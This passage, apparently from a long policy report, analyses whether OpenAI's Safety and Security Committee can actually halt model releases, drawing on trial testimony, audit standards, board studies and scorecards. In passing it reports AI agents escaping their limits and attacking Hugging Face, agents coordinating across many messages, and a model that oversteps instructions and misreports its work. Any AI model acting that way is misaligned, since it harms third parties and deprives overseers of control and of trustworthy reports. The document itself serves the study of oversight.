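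California's SB 53 provides another channel. Large developers must let employees who work on catastrophic risks report dangers anonymously, and must share the reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, so the chair of the SSC should receive them too. But under a quarterly schedule, a report filed in late May could reach the directors as late as August, after the July attack.

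### Documents and interview questions

Most of the uncertainty about the SSC comes from facts that only OpenAI has. An attorney general could demand many of the documents below, and OpenAI could publish some of them voluntarily. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to cover several of these subjects in its annual public report on its mission.

| Test | Documents to request | Questions for interviews |
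|---|---|---|
| Information | SSC agendas and minutes from May to July 2026; dated copies of everything the committee received before a recent launch; the rules for escalating incidents | When did you first hear that agents had escaped their limits, and from whom? Do you see raw test results or a summary? Has a manager ever corrected something you had relied on? |
| Staff | The contract under paragraph 13; the committee's budget; a list of people who work for it, with their employer and hours | Who reads the technical reports for you? Has the company ever refused or delayed a request for staff? Could you hire an expert this week without management's permission? |
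| Independence | Conflict-of-interest declarations; records of who withdrew from which discussions; the SSC's current membership | Which directors have a financial interest in the launch date? Who advises the nonprofit when its interests differ from the company's? Could the full board reverse your halt? |
| Safety of informants | Policies on sensitive information, with every revision date; anonymised records of complaints and their outcomes; the investigation of the three researchers | Can an employee reach the committee without telling a manager? Did the committee know about the dismissals in advance? What happened to the last person who brought it bad news? |

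The questions work best when the interviewer asks them separately of a committee member, a manager and a tester. If the committee member remembers hearing about the containment failures in June and the manager remembers telling the committee in late July, the interviewer can check the minutes and emails to see who is right. Questions about dates and documents are also harder to answer vaguely than a question about whether the committee felt well informed. A director who never received a warning may sincerely answer yes to that question.

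## Interpreting vetoes, delays and the absence of both

A safety board's past decisions are the closest thing to direct evidence of its effective power, but they are easy to misread. When a board delays a release, the executive may have wanted the delay anyway, and when a board never objects, managers may either fear it or ignore it. An observer should therefore sort events by type before counting them, and record what the executive wanted before the board acted.

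### A coding scheme for events

Six codes cover most of what can happen when an overseer reviews a release.

| Code | What happens | What it suggests about effective power |
|---|---|---|
| Formal halt | The overseer forbids a release or orders a withdrawal, and the model stays out of use | Strong evidence of power, if the executive wanted to launch |
| Formal delay | The overseer formally asks for or orders a postponement, and the date moves | Good evidence of power, if the executive wanted the earlier date |
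| Delay caused by questions | The overseer asks for more data, and the launch waits for the answer | Some evidence that managers treat the review as a step they cannot skip |
| Release with conditions | The model goes out with limits that the overseer demanded | Depends on what the limits cost and whether the company keeps them |
| Objection overruled | The overseer objects, and the release goes ahead unchanged | Strong evidence of weakness |
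| Review bypassed | The company releases the model before the overseer has reviewed it | Strong evidence of weakness, unless the company made an honest mistake and corrected it |

Each entry should also list the date, the model, the activity (release, training or internal use), the source, and who first proposed the restraint. If managers refuse a request for delay, the event counts as an overruled objection. If the executive holds a model back without pressure from the overseer, it counts as self-restraint and belongs in a separate list. An entry with no known proposer should stay marked "unknown" and should not be credited to the overseer.

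Two events from before OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) existed show how the codes work. Microsoft began testing GPT-4 in India before the two companies' joint safety board had approved the test, so this is coded as a bypassed review. Rosie Campbell, who described the test at the *Musk v. Altman* trial, did not think that model was very dangerous. She told the court that the company needed "to set strong precedents" before the technology became more powerful, TechCrunch reports. The code records whether the company followed the procedure, so it applies even though the model did no harm.

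The second event is harder to code. Musk's lawyer contended that Sam Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Mira Murati testified that Altman had misinformed her about a model's review, but she also said that she checked with the general counsel and made sure the model was reviewed anyway. That detail comes from a brief summary, Tokenfeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety*, so the transcript would be a better source. If both accounts concern the same model and Murati is right, she stopped it from skipping the review. The entry should read "disputed" until someone checks the transcript.

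### What Kolter said about the committee

In November 2025, Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, told O'Brien that his committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He would not say whether it had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential. The right entry at that point was "unknown", since a chair bound by confidentiality would decline to answer whether or not the committee had intervened.

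Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript of Kolter's trial testimony on 12 May 2026, in which he recalled two times when the committee "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that "many other times" the committee asked for information or data before its final review, which delayed the model "as well". He also said that the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority. Lopatto and Field, who reported live from the courtroom, also give the figure of two formal requests.

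Under the coding scheme, this counts as two formal delays and an unknown number of delays caused by questions. Kolter spoke only of requesting the two formal delays, but his "as well" implies that those launches were delayed too. He chairs the committee and testified while OpenAI was presenting its side, so he had reasons to portray it as active. But he was under oath, and Musk's lawyers could question him. His testimony is good evidence that the SSC has affected release dates.

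The absence of pushback is much weaker evidence that the SSC could delay a launch against the executive's wishes, because it fits several explanations. Managers may not have seriously minded any of the requests, perhaps because they already doubted the two models or because the delays lasted only a few days. Or they may have accepted costly delays because they respected the committee's authority, which would mean the committee had effective power.

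Kolter did not name the models or say how long the delays lasted, and nobody has published what changed before the launches went ahead. Public announcements do not show which delays the committee requested. In July 2025, for example, Altman postponed an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), saying OpenAI needed more time for safety tests. That postponement could have been one of the committee's two requests or management's own idea.

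The total number of reviews is also missing. OpenAI released at least a dozen models between September 2024, when the committee received its powers, and Kolter's testimony. Two formal delays in 12 reviews would be a rate of one in six. If the committee also reviewed minor versions and new products, for a total of 40 reviews, the rate would be one in twenty.

Not For Private Gain marks OpenAI as "compliant" with the clause that lets the SSC require safeguards, and cites Kolter's testimony. This is a fair judgement of OpenAI's compliance so far, because no refusal has become public. Establishing whether the SSC has effective power would require a case in which a manager argued for the original release date and lost.

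### A dismissal that did not last

The best-documented open conflict at OpenAI is the dismissal of Altman in November 2023. The nonprofit's board undoubtedly had the right to dismiss the chief executive, but it had to reinstate him within five days.

The board had six members. Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Natasha McCauley voted for the dismissal. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, the chair.

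| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 November 2023 | The board dismisses Altman, makes Murati interim chief executive and removes Brockman as chair; Brockman resigns from the company |
| 18–19 November | Investors and senior staff press for Altman's return; talks fail, and the board replaces Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch |
| 20 November | Microsoft says it will hire Altman, Brockman and colleagues who follow them; more than 700 of about 770 employees threaten to leave unless the board resigns |
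| 21–22 November | The directors agree to Altman's return under a new board |
| March 2024 | OpenAI publishes a summary of an outside law firm's review, and Altman rejoins the board |

The board's main stated reason was that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its work. Its announcement gave no examples. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been concerned about Altman for about a year before the vote. Former directors again faulted Altman's honesty and integrity at the 2026 trial, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026). The public therefore learned most of the directors' case too late to help the directors.

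The directors could appoint a new chief executive, but employees could quit en masse rather than work for one. Sutskever changed sides and signed the employees' letter. He testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026).

Microsoft had a great deal of effective power over the outcome of the dismissal, with almost no formal power. It had no seat on the board and no vote on the dismissal. Lopatto and Field report from the trial that it had a right to approve some transactions and had contributed more than 90 percent of OpenAI's initial investments. It also supplied the computers OpenAI used to train its models. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told the court that the early investment had been a significant risk, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.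 He had a strong interest in keeping the team together. His offer of jobs made the employees' threat to leave believable, because they could continue similar work together.

The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion but had moved quickly and had not warned important partners, made a full inquiry or let Altman answer their concerns. It also found that they had not expected to destabilise the company. OpenAI's new board commissioned the review and published only a summary, so outsiders cannot check how the firm weighed the evidence.

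People who followed the events explain the board's defeat in several ways:

- **Poor preparation.** The directors did not line up support or explain themselves, so employees heard mainly from Altman's allies.
- **Money.** Employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and a collapse would have cost many of them a fortune.
- **Loyalty or honest disagreement.** Employees may have thought Altman a good leader and the board mistaken.
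- **Microsoft's offer.** Without another place to go, fewer people might have risked signing.

Both explanations could be true, and the record doesn't fully show how much each mattered. The share sale and Microsoft's offer would have weakened even a well-prepared board. Preparation probably still mattered, since Murati, who would have had to run the company, asked the directors for a fuller justification. A better-prepared board with the same powers could have succeeded if preparation was the main problem. But if money and Microsoft were decisive, a future board would face even greater pressure, because OpenAI's valuation in spring 2026 was about ten times higher than it was then.

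Altman's defenders can say that the reversal corrected a bad decision. Even if they are right, the board could not make its decision hold.

The episode is weaker evidence about whether the SSC could stop a launch. WilmerHale found that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal, so the directors had no failed test to show the staff. Delaying a model by a month would also affect employees much less than losing their chief executive. A committee with a clear test result might therefore keep the engineers' support, which the 2023 board lost.

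### Who decided on the pauses of 2026

OpenAI held back several activities after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

| Restraint | Activity | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | Research | OpenAI reviewed each type of work separately before resuming it |
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models intended for deployment | Training | OpenAI resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls |
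| Pause on Astra work that did not meet new security requirements, from 7 August | Development and internal use | Many tasks were still on hold on 18 August |
| Hold on the largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Training | OpenAI restarted it on 28 August |
| Limited access to Astra's advanced cyber capabilities, from its release on 3 September | Release | OpenAI planned to widen access for defensive work |
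| Cancellation of the GPT-6.1 Astra release, reported on 28 September | Release | OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same base model |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes large costs and delays to the company's research. The company estimates that the new monitoring alone takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. These costs and delays make it harder to dismiss the pauses as publicity. They are evidence that someone at OpenAI was willing to accept them for the sake of caution, but not that the SSC required anyone to do so.

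OpenAI's announcements attribute the decisions to "we" and do not mention the SSC. They include *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which announced the first Astra pause, and *Path to Astra*, which announced the model's Critical rating. The SSC may have taken part privately. But OpenAI named the committee in July when it announced the Hugging Face review, so the committee's absence from the later announcements is a slight reason to think management took the lead.

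The speed of the August decision supports the same conclusion. OpenAI wrote on 7 August that it had concluded only the night before that it could not rule out the Critical level. The committee's part-time members could have met that evening, but managers probably acted first. That would have been the normal procedure, since the Preparedness Framework leaves such decisions to leadership.

The framework itself may have had some influence. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's rules required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. A published rule can restrain managers who would be embarrassed to break it. This restraint is weaker than a committee's veto because the managers can rewrite the rule.

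Astra's release could count as a "release with conditions" if the SSC had demanded the strengthened protections against harmful cyber activity that OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), these protections could mistakenly interrupt ordinary customers' legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity. No public source identifies who proposed them, so the entry stays "unknown".

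The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is even less informative about the committee. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) presents the delay as the company's choice. A model that oversteps its instructions and misreports its work is also a poor product, so managers had a commercial reason to withhold it with or without a committee.

They also had reasons to release it. Jackson notes that the news came just before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. He expected some people to call the cancellation a publicity stunt, but noted that investors had been reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. The decision probably did hurt OpenAI's business.

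The timing does not show whether Paul Christiano, who had joined the nonprofit's board less than three weeks earlier, influenced the decision. Managers may have read the test results and decided on their own.

Three dates would do more to settle the matter: when managers decided to withhold the model, when the SSC first saw the test results, and when the SSC gave its view. If managers were still preparing the launch after the SSC had objected, the event was a formal halt. If they had dropped the launch before they told the SSC, it was self-restraint, which does not show that the SSC could have stopped them.

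### Why a strong overseer may seldom use its veto

Managers may also have dropped a launch because they expected the committee to refuse it. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this kind of influence the rule of anticipated reactions in *Constitutional Government and Politics* (1937). If an official expects parliament to reject a proposal, he may change it before parliament sees it. Parliament has then influenced the policy without a vote, and a historian who counted rejected proposals would miss that influence.

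A launch manager at an AI company might see a bad test result three weeks before a planned release. She expects the safety committee to reject the release, so she postpones it and fixes the problem before asking for approval. The minutes then record an unconditional approval, just as they would if the committee approved everything and the model had been ready on time.

Merger control shows that a regulator can have great power even if it prohibits very little. In the ten years before it blocked the merger of the train makers Siemens and Alstom in 2019, the European Commission approved more than 3,000 mergers and blocked fewer than ten. Companies still hire lawyers to judge what the Commission will accept, offer to sell parts of their business to win approval, and withdraw deals they expect it to block. They have reason to fear a prohibition because the few that the Commission issues remain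 in force.

Deterrence is also a convenient excuse for a weak board. Its defenders can say that every quiet year proves how much managers fear it. To avoid this, an observer should look for traces that deterrence would leave behind:

- Managers change a launch plan shortly before they submit it for review.
- Emails or meeting notes give the committee's likely objection as the reason for a change.
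- Managers are more careful with decisions the committee controls than with similar decisions it does not.
- They become less careful after the committee loses a power or a respected member.

Comparing releases with internal use at OpenAI gives a little evidence about whether oversight makes the company more careful. The SSC may halt a release, but its power over internal use is unclear. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the company wants all its development to be safe but has "an extremely high bar" when it ships a model to users. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* reports that most of the company's incidents with rogue agents came from internal evaluations, not from customers' use of its models. OpenAI may take more care where an overseer can stop it. It may also take more care where customers can see mistakes, or its internal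 tests may be riskier because staff switch off the usual safeguards. Emails about planned launches would help distinguish between these explanations.

An overseer also needs a way to find the cases that deserve a veto. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two methods. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress checks a sample of an agency's work for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups learn what the agency is doing, complain, and seek a remedy. The paper argues that critics who saw few patrols wrongly concluded that Congress neglected oversight. Fire alarms can take less of legislators' time and effort, and they direct legislators to the problems that affected people care about most.

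The SSC uses patrols when it reviews models before release. For most other activities it probably depends on alarms, because its few part-time members cannot watch every test. The absence of alarms is reassuring only if people can see the danger and feel safe reporting it. In July 2026 the first public alarm came from the victim, Hugging Face. McCubbins and Schwartz's argument relies on affected citizens, who normally learn about a dangerous model only after it has affected them. Most of the useful alarms must therefore come from employees. If they fear dismissal, the SSC's silence offers little reassurance.

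The committee could use a drill to test whether reports of serious problems reach it. A tester would file a realistic report, with only a few people knowing that it was a drill, and the committee would record how long the report took to reach its members. If the report never arrived, years without a veto would be weaker evidence that no serious problems had occurred.

### How often boards disagree with management

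Base rates from other boards help show whether a committee's record is unusual. Few outsiders see board minutes, but Miriam Schwartz-Ziv and Michael Weisbach obtained them for eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a substantial stake. In *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2013), they coded each issue that the boards and their committees discussed.

The directors disagreed with the chief executive on only 2.5 percent of issues. On 99 percent, management presented them with a single option. They asked for more information or an update on 8 percent of issues and took an initiative of their own on 8.1 percent. But in 63 percent of meetings, they did at least one of these things or voted differently from the chief executive.

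The right comparison for a safety committee depends on what counts as one decision. If each launch is a single issue, the 2.5 percent rate implies an average of one disagreement in 40 launches. If each launch review covers 20 issues, and the same rate applies independently to each, the chance of at least one disagreement per launch is about 40 percent. An index that compares two committees without fixing this unit could make the same behaviour look passive or combative.

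The Israeli boards requested information roughly three times as often as they disagreed. Kolter's account of two formal requests and "many" requests for data is similar, so the SSC's record looks normal for a working board. But that may be too low a standard for a safety committee, which exists for cases in which directors and managers may want different things. The study covered mainly ordinary business, on which they usually want the same thing. Minutes can also miss disagreements settled before the meeting.

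In China, stock-market rules have required listed companies to disclose how independent directors vote. Wei Jiang, Hualin Wan and Shan Zhao studied these votes in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (2016). Directors who were earlier in their careers or had stronger reputations to protect were more likely to dissent. Dissenters later gained more board seats elsewhere. Dissent also benefited companies, and much of that benefit came from how shareholders, lenders and regulators responded when they learned of it.

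The SSC's formal requests stayed secret until a lawsuit made them public, so outsiders could not respond to them at the time. If Jiang and colleagues' finding applies here, publishing the committee's objections, even a few months late, could give it more influence. Publication could also make members more cautious in private discussion, and the published version would have to omit details that help attackers.

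Vetoes also depend on how far the two sides disagree. US President George W. Bush vetoed no bills in his first five and a half years, during most of which his party controlled Congress. After the opposing party won both houses, he vetoed eleven bills in two years, though his constitutional power had not changed. A safety committee may likewise have a quiet record because it and the chief executive want the same thing. Such a record would be little evidence of what would happen in a future dispute.

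### What ten releases without a veto imply

Probability can show how much a record without vetoes should change an observer's mind about a committee. Suppose a committee has reviewed ten releases and vetoed none, and the observer beforehand thought it equally likely to be effective or ineffective. Assume that an effective committee would veto 10 percent of releases and an ineffective one would veto none.

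An effective committee lets a single release through with probability 0.9, so it lets all ten through with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. An ineffective committee does so with certainty. With even starting odds, the chance that the committee is effective is

0.35 / (0.35 + 1) ≈ 0.26

The empty record has lowered the observer's estimate from 50 to about 26 percent. But if managers fear the effective committee and fix most problems before asking for approval, it might need to veto only 2 percent of releases. The chance of no veto in ten releases would then rise to 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, and the estimate would fall only to 45 percent.

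The same calculation for other veto rates and longer records gives these chances that the committee is effective:

| Effective committee's veto rate | After 10 releases without a veto | After 20 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 11% | Below 1% |
| 5% | 37% | 26% | 7% |
| 2% | 45% | 40% | 27% |

With strong deterrence, an observer needs about 50 releases to learn as much as from ten without it. Few developers release 50 important models before their technology, management or committee changes. After ten releases, an observer who cannot tell which type of effective committee to expect, and gives the 10 and 2 percent rates equal weight, would put the probability that the committee is effective at about 37 percent.

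The calculation treats each release as an independent test, but ten small updates to one model may test the committee only once. The result also depends on the starting probability. Someone who initially put the chance that the committee was effective at 20 percent would lower it to 8 percent with the 10 percent veto rate, and to 17 percent with the 2 percent rate.

Assuming that an ineffective committee never vetoes or delays a release would make a single delay proof of effectiveness, even if the chief executive had wanted the delay. Interpreting Kolter's two formal requests therefore requires a more realistic assumption. Suppose the SSC reviewed 20 releases, and an effective committee would formally delay 10 percent of them. An ineffective committee would still obtain delays that managers did not mind.

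If managers would have welcomed such a delay for 3 percent of releases, two delays in 20 releases raise the chance that the committee is effective from 50 to about 74 percent. If they would have welcomed one for 8 percent, the chance rises only to 51 percent, and an observer learns almost nothing from the testimony. Because the estimate depends on how often OpenAI's managers would have welcomed a delay, the launch dates they wanted before each request would be more informative than a longer list of requests.

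## What audits and scorecards of AI companies can show

OpenAI's calendars and emails probably show which launch dates managers wanted before the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) asked for a delay. Outsiders cannot read these records, but an auditor could. Auditors have an established method to find out whether a review influenced a decision. They test whether a control is well designed and, separately, whether it operates.

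### Testing design and operation

A control is any step meant to prevent or catch a mistake, such as a second signature on a large payment or a safety review before a launch. AS 2201, the American standard for auditing listed companies' financial controls, requires auditors to test both the design and the operation of these controls. A control is well designed if it would achieve its purpose when people with enough authority and competence follow it as written. It operates effectively if the people who carry it out do follow it as written and have that authority and competence.

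A test of a control's design is roughly a test of formal power, and a test of its operation is roughly a test of effective power. But a design test also covers whether a rule would work if everyone obeyed it, so a committee with an undisputed right to halt launches would fail if its rules let it learn of a launch a day too late. A control can also pass an operating test even if no one has ever resisted it. If a committee reviewed 12 launches on time and agreed with management about all 12, an auditor can confirm that the reviews took place but not that managers would have obeyed a refusal.

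To understand how a control operates, an auditor usually begins with a walkthrough, which follows one case through the records from beginning to end. For the release of an AI model at OpenAI, the walkthrough might look like this:

| Step | Record to find | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Testers finish their evaluations | Raw results with dates and times | Did they test the same version that the company launched? |
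| The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes its recommendation | Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | Do the reports leave out a bad result? |
| The SSC reviews the release | Dated copies of what it received; minutes | Did members have days to read the material, or hours? |
| Leadership decides | A dated decision with a name on it | Did the decision come after the reviews? |
| The model goes live | Deployment log | Were the promised safeguards working at that moment? |

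A review can come before a launch and still be too late to change it, so auditors should check more than the order of the dates. Suppose a model goes live on a Thursday morning, and the minutes show that the committee reviewed it on Wednesday afternoon. This launch would pass a checklist. But if the sales team had promised the model to a large customer ten days earlier, and the engineers who could stop the launch needed two days' notice, the review could not have prevented the release. The auditor should look for a point in the launch plan at which someone was waiting for the committee's answer.

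AS 2201 ranks kinds of audit evidence by strength. Asking people what they do is the weakest and is never enough alone. Watching them do it is better, reading the documents they produced is better still, and repeating the control independently is usually best. Zico Kolter's testimony that the SSC had twice formally requested a delay is the weakest kind, although he gave it under oath. A dated copy of each request would be stronger, because it would be documentary evidence. To repeat the control, an auditor could give an independent expert the material the SSC had and ask whether the expert would have approved the launch.

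A walkthrough covers a single case, so auditors then test a sample of others. If staff skip a control 5 percent of the time, a random sample of 59 cases has a 95 percent chance of including at least one failure. A sample that size is practical for a company with thousands of payments, but a developer may launch only a dozen models in two years. If two of the 12 launches bypassed the review, a random sample of four would miss both 42 percent of the time, and even a sample of eight would miss both 9 percent of the time, so the auditor should check all 12. Sampling is more useful for frequent decisions, such as whether to stop an internal test after a monitoring alert.

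The auditor should take the list of launches from the deployment log instead of the committee's minutes. A launch that bypassed the committee would not appear in the minutes, so an auditor who relied on them would conclude that the committee had reviewed every launch.

OpenAI's rules make an operating test of the SSC harder. They allow a launch without the committee's consent, so a launch file can comply with them without mentioning the SSC. An auditor reading such a file could not tell whether the members had considered the launch and accepted it or had never heard of it. OpenAI could fix this design weakness by having the committee record a decision on every launch, including a decision not to object.

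### Four kinds of outside examination

Nobody is publicly known to have run these tests on a frontier developer's safety committee. Illinois will require audits of developers from 2028. Until then, outsiders must rely on four other kinds of examination:

- **Scorecards** grade companies, as Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) does.
- **Compliance reviews** compare a company's conduct with a list of its promises. Not For Private Gain published one about OpenAI in September 2026.
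- **Investigations** reconstruct a particular event. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, investigated the Hugging Face attack in August 2026.
- **Embedded assessments** give outside evaluators access to staff, models or records inside a company, as OpenAI agreed to do in November 2026.

| Kind | Access | Payer | Right to publish | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorecard | Public documents and companies' answers to a survey | The publisher | Unrestricted | Mostly the company |
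| Compliance review | Public documents and court testimony | The reviewers' own organisations | Unrestricted | The company and the overseer, from outside |
| Investigation | Internal records of one event, for six days on site | METR's general policy is to take no payment from developers for evaluations | The investigators published a report | The AI agents' behaviour |
| Embedded assessment | Selected models, data and staff, for weeks or months | Differs between assessors; at least one takes no payment | Assessors write their own reports, but OpenAI can ask for redactions | The models and the company's tests of them |

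The examiners who can publish most freely have the least access. None of the four examples in the table involves testing an overseer from the inside.

### Grades from public documents

The Future of Life Institute published the summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index in July. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. For governance and accountability, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C−, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D−. Z.ai, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F.

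These grades do not measure a safety board's power. The governance category has four indicators. In the summer 2025 edition, one covered a company's structure and mandate, and the other three covered whistleblowing. The indicators are probably similar in 2026, since the institute's advice to Meta refers to a score for the quality of Meta's whistleblowing policy. Reviewers choose their own weights, but if all six categories count equally, and so do the four governance indicators, a company's structure accounts for about 4 percent of its overall grade. A company could earn a good governance grade mainly by protecting employees who speak up, which is valuable but does not give a committee the power to stop a launch.

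The institute's written advice is more useful for this purpose than a grade of C or C−. It recommends that OpenAI remove its leadership's ability to override the SAG. It also says that it remains unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives. Both comments identify a specific weakness in who holds formal power.

The reviewers worked mainly from public policies, research and company disclosures. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey. These companies also have the four lowest overall scores. Companies that neglect safety may also ignore surveys, or the reviewers may have given these four lower scores partly because they had less information about them. A low grade can therefore reflect poor safety practices,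 limited disclosure, or both.

The panel is so small that one reviewer can change a company's grade. If six reviewers gave a company a B in some category and the seventh gave it an F, the average would fall from 3.0 to about 2.6, a C+ on the institute's scale. Two of the seven have opposed OpenAI in disputes. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which has repeatedly criticised the company, and Stuart Russell was Elon Musk's expert witness against it. Both know the subject well, and their views may be right. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't check whether these two graded OpenAI more harshly than the others.

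The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026. The reviewers could have known about Kolter's testimony of 12 May, but not about the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's pauses or Anthropic's prospectus. Anthropic's B grade therefore predates the public disclosure of the founders' special share.

The *OpenAI Report Card*, which appeared in November, covers later events but only one company, and it gives its verdicts in words. On nonprofit control, it finds that OpenAI met the minimum requirements "but not the intent". On AI safety, it concludes that OpenAI removed safety from its mission and has since dismantled safety teams.

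The verdicts are unsigned, which makes the publisher hard to identify. The writers mention a letter they sent to California's attorney general in May 2026 about OpenAI's board, so they probably belong to one of the groups that lobbied over the restructuring. Without the publisher's name, readers cannot check who funds the work or what else the publisher wants from OpenAI.

Paragraph 13 of OpenAI's agreement with California requires the for-profit company to give the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs. The card misdescribes this as a requirement that the foundation staff the SSC properly. The difference matters because a poorly staffed committee could be the company's fault for refusing a request for staff or the foundation's fault for never making one.

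The card and Not For Private Gain also reach opposite verdicts on OpenAI's mission. The card criticises OpenAI for dropping explicit references to safety from its mission statement as part of the restructuring. Not For Private Gain rates the promise to keep the mission unchanged as "compliant", because OpenAI has announced no change since the restructuring. Both can be right about the facts, because Not For Private Gain's starting date excludes the change in wording that the card counts.

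The card is more useful as a guide to documents. It links to material from *Musk v. Altman* about directors' business interests, including Sam Altman's stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, which has been negotiating to sell power to OpenAI. Anyone assessing the independence of OpenAI's directors should read those documents and judge for themselves.

### Twenty promises and the evidence for them

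Not For Private Gain checked 20 commitments from OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware, and gave a rating and a reason for each. Readers can check those reasons, so the review is easier to verify than a single grade.

| Rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 | Headquarters stay in California; SSC can require safeguards |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | SSC has a contractual approval right; its chair can observe company board meetings |
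| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Directors consider only the mission on safety; company provides staff and resources; most directors are independent |
| Partially compliant | 1 | OpenAI reduces risks to teenagers |
| Compliance uncertain | 1 | Company has conflict-of-interest policies and independent committees |
| To be determined | 2 | Nonprofit appoints a second director who is not on the company's board; company publishes an annual report on its mission |

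OpenAI kept 13 of 20 promises (65 percent) if the first two rows both count as kept, but 5 of 20 (25 percent) if only the confirmed promises count.

"Presumed compliant" means that there is no public sign of a breach. An auditor would call those eight commitments untested. One of them is the SSC's approval right, which the reviewers presume is in place although OpenAI has disclosed nothing about the contract.

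Four of the five confirmed commitments are visible from outside the company. They concern its headquarters, the nonprofit's controlling shares, the wording of the mission and the publication of the OpenAI Charter, a statement of the company's principles. Only the fifth, the SSC's power to require safeguards, involves an overseer using its powers, and the reviewers relied on Kolter's testimony to confirm it. The review therefore has much more evidence about how oversight is designed than about how it works in practice.

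The reviewers do not always treat missing information the same way. They give OpenAI the benefit of the doubt on the unpublished approval right, but rate the promise of staff and resources "potentially noncompliant" even though that contract is also unpublished. They have some reason for the difference, since the nonprofit had announced no hires for oversight, but the SSC may be getting unannounced help from company employees. "Unknown, with some bad signs" would describe the evidence better.

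Their doubt about the mission-only duty has weaker support. They cite the Hugging Face attack and other incidents to question whether the company gives safety enough priority. A serious failure is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show what the directors considered. The directors may have thought only about the mission and misjudged the danger, or they may never have discussed the tests.

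The five authors work for Encode and for Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. They had campaigned for stricter controls on OpenAI, so readers might expect harsh ratings, but the eight presumptions in OpenAI's favour suggest that they tried to be fair. Encode's founder also sat on the AI Safety Index's panel, so the index and the review are not fully independent.

Some ratings are already out of date. Paul Christiano's appointment as a second director who does not sit on the company's board raises the number of confirmed commitments to six. OpenAI's first annual report on its mission was due around the end of October. California's lawsuit gives more reason to examine the mission-only duty, but it still does not show what the directors considered.

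### Six days with OpenAI's records

METR and Redwood Research could study internal records that scorecard writers never see. Their report of 26 August covers the agents' behaviour, reasoning and cooperation during the Hugging Face attack.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a researcher from another organisation at first had only two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, but the article's account of the time on site is specific enough for either side to correct.

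The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Three people reading for eight hours a day over all six days would have had about seven seconds for each. The investigators therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability they described as "significantly worse" than those of human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote afterwards that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details.

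The investigators deserve credit for publishing these limits. Their broad findings are probably more reliable than details that nobody had time to check by hand, because many messages can support a broad finding, while a detail may depend on one AI agent's summary.

The report was about the agents and did not establish what OpenAI's overseers knew. Investigating the SSC would have required different records, such as the committee's inbox, its minutes and managers' notes about what to tell it.

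WilmerHale's review of Sam Altman's dismissal examined OpenAI's board, but OpenAI published only a summary. A useful investigation of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee would need access to the committee's conduct, as WilmerHale had to the board's, and the ability to publish a detailed report, as METR and Redwood had.

### What OpenAI agreed with its embedded assessors

Before 2026, outside evaluators mainly tested AI models. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes these assessments as a way to confirm or add evidence for the company's claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. An evaluator who sees only the model cannot find out how employees use it or what managers do with a bad result. After the Hugging Face attack, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

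OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names four assessors.

| Assessor | What it examines | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Harmful or unintended behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of monitoring, depends on further agreement |
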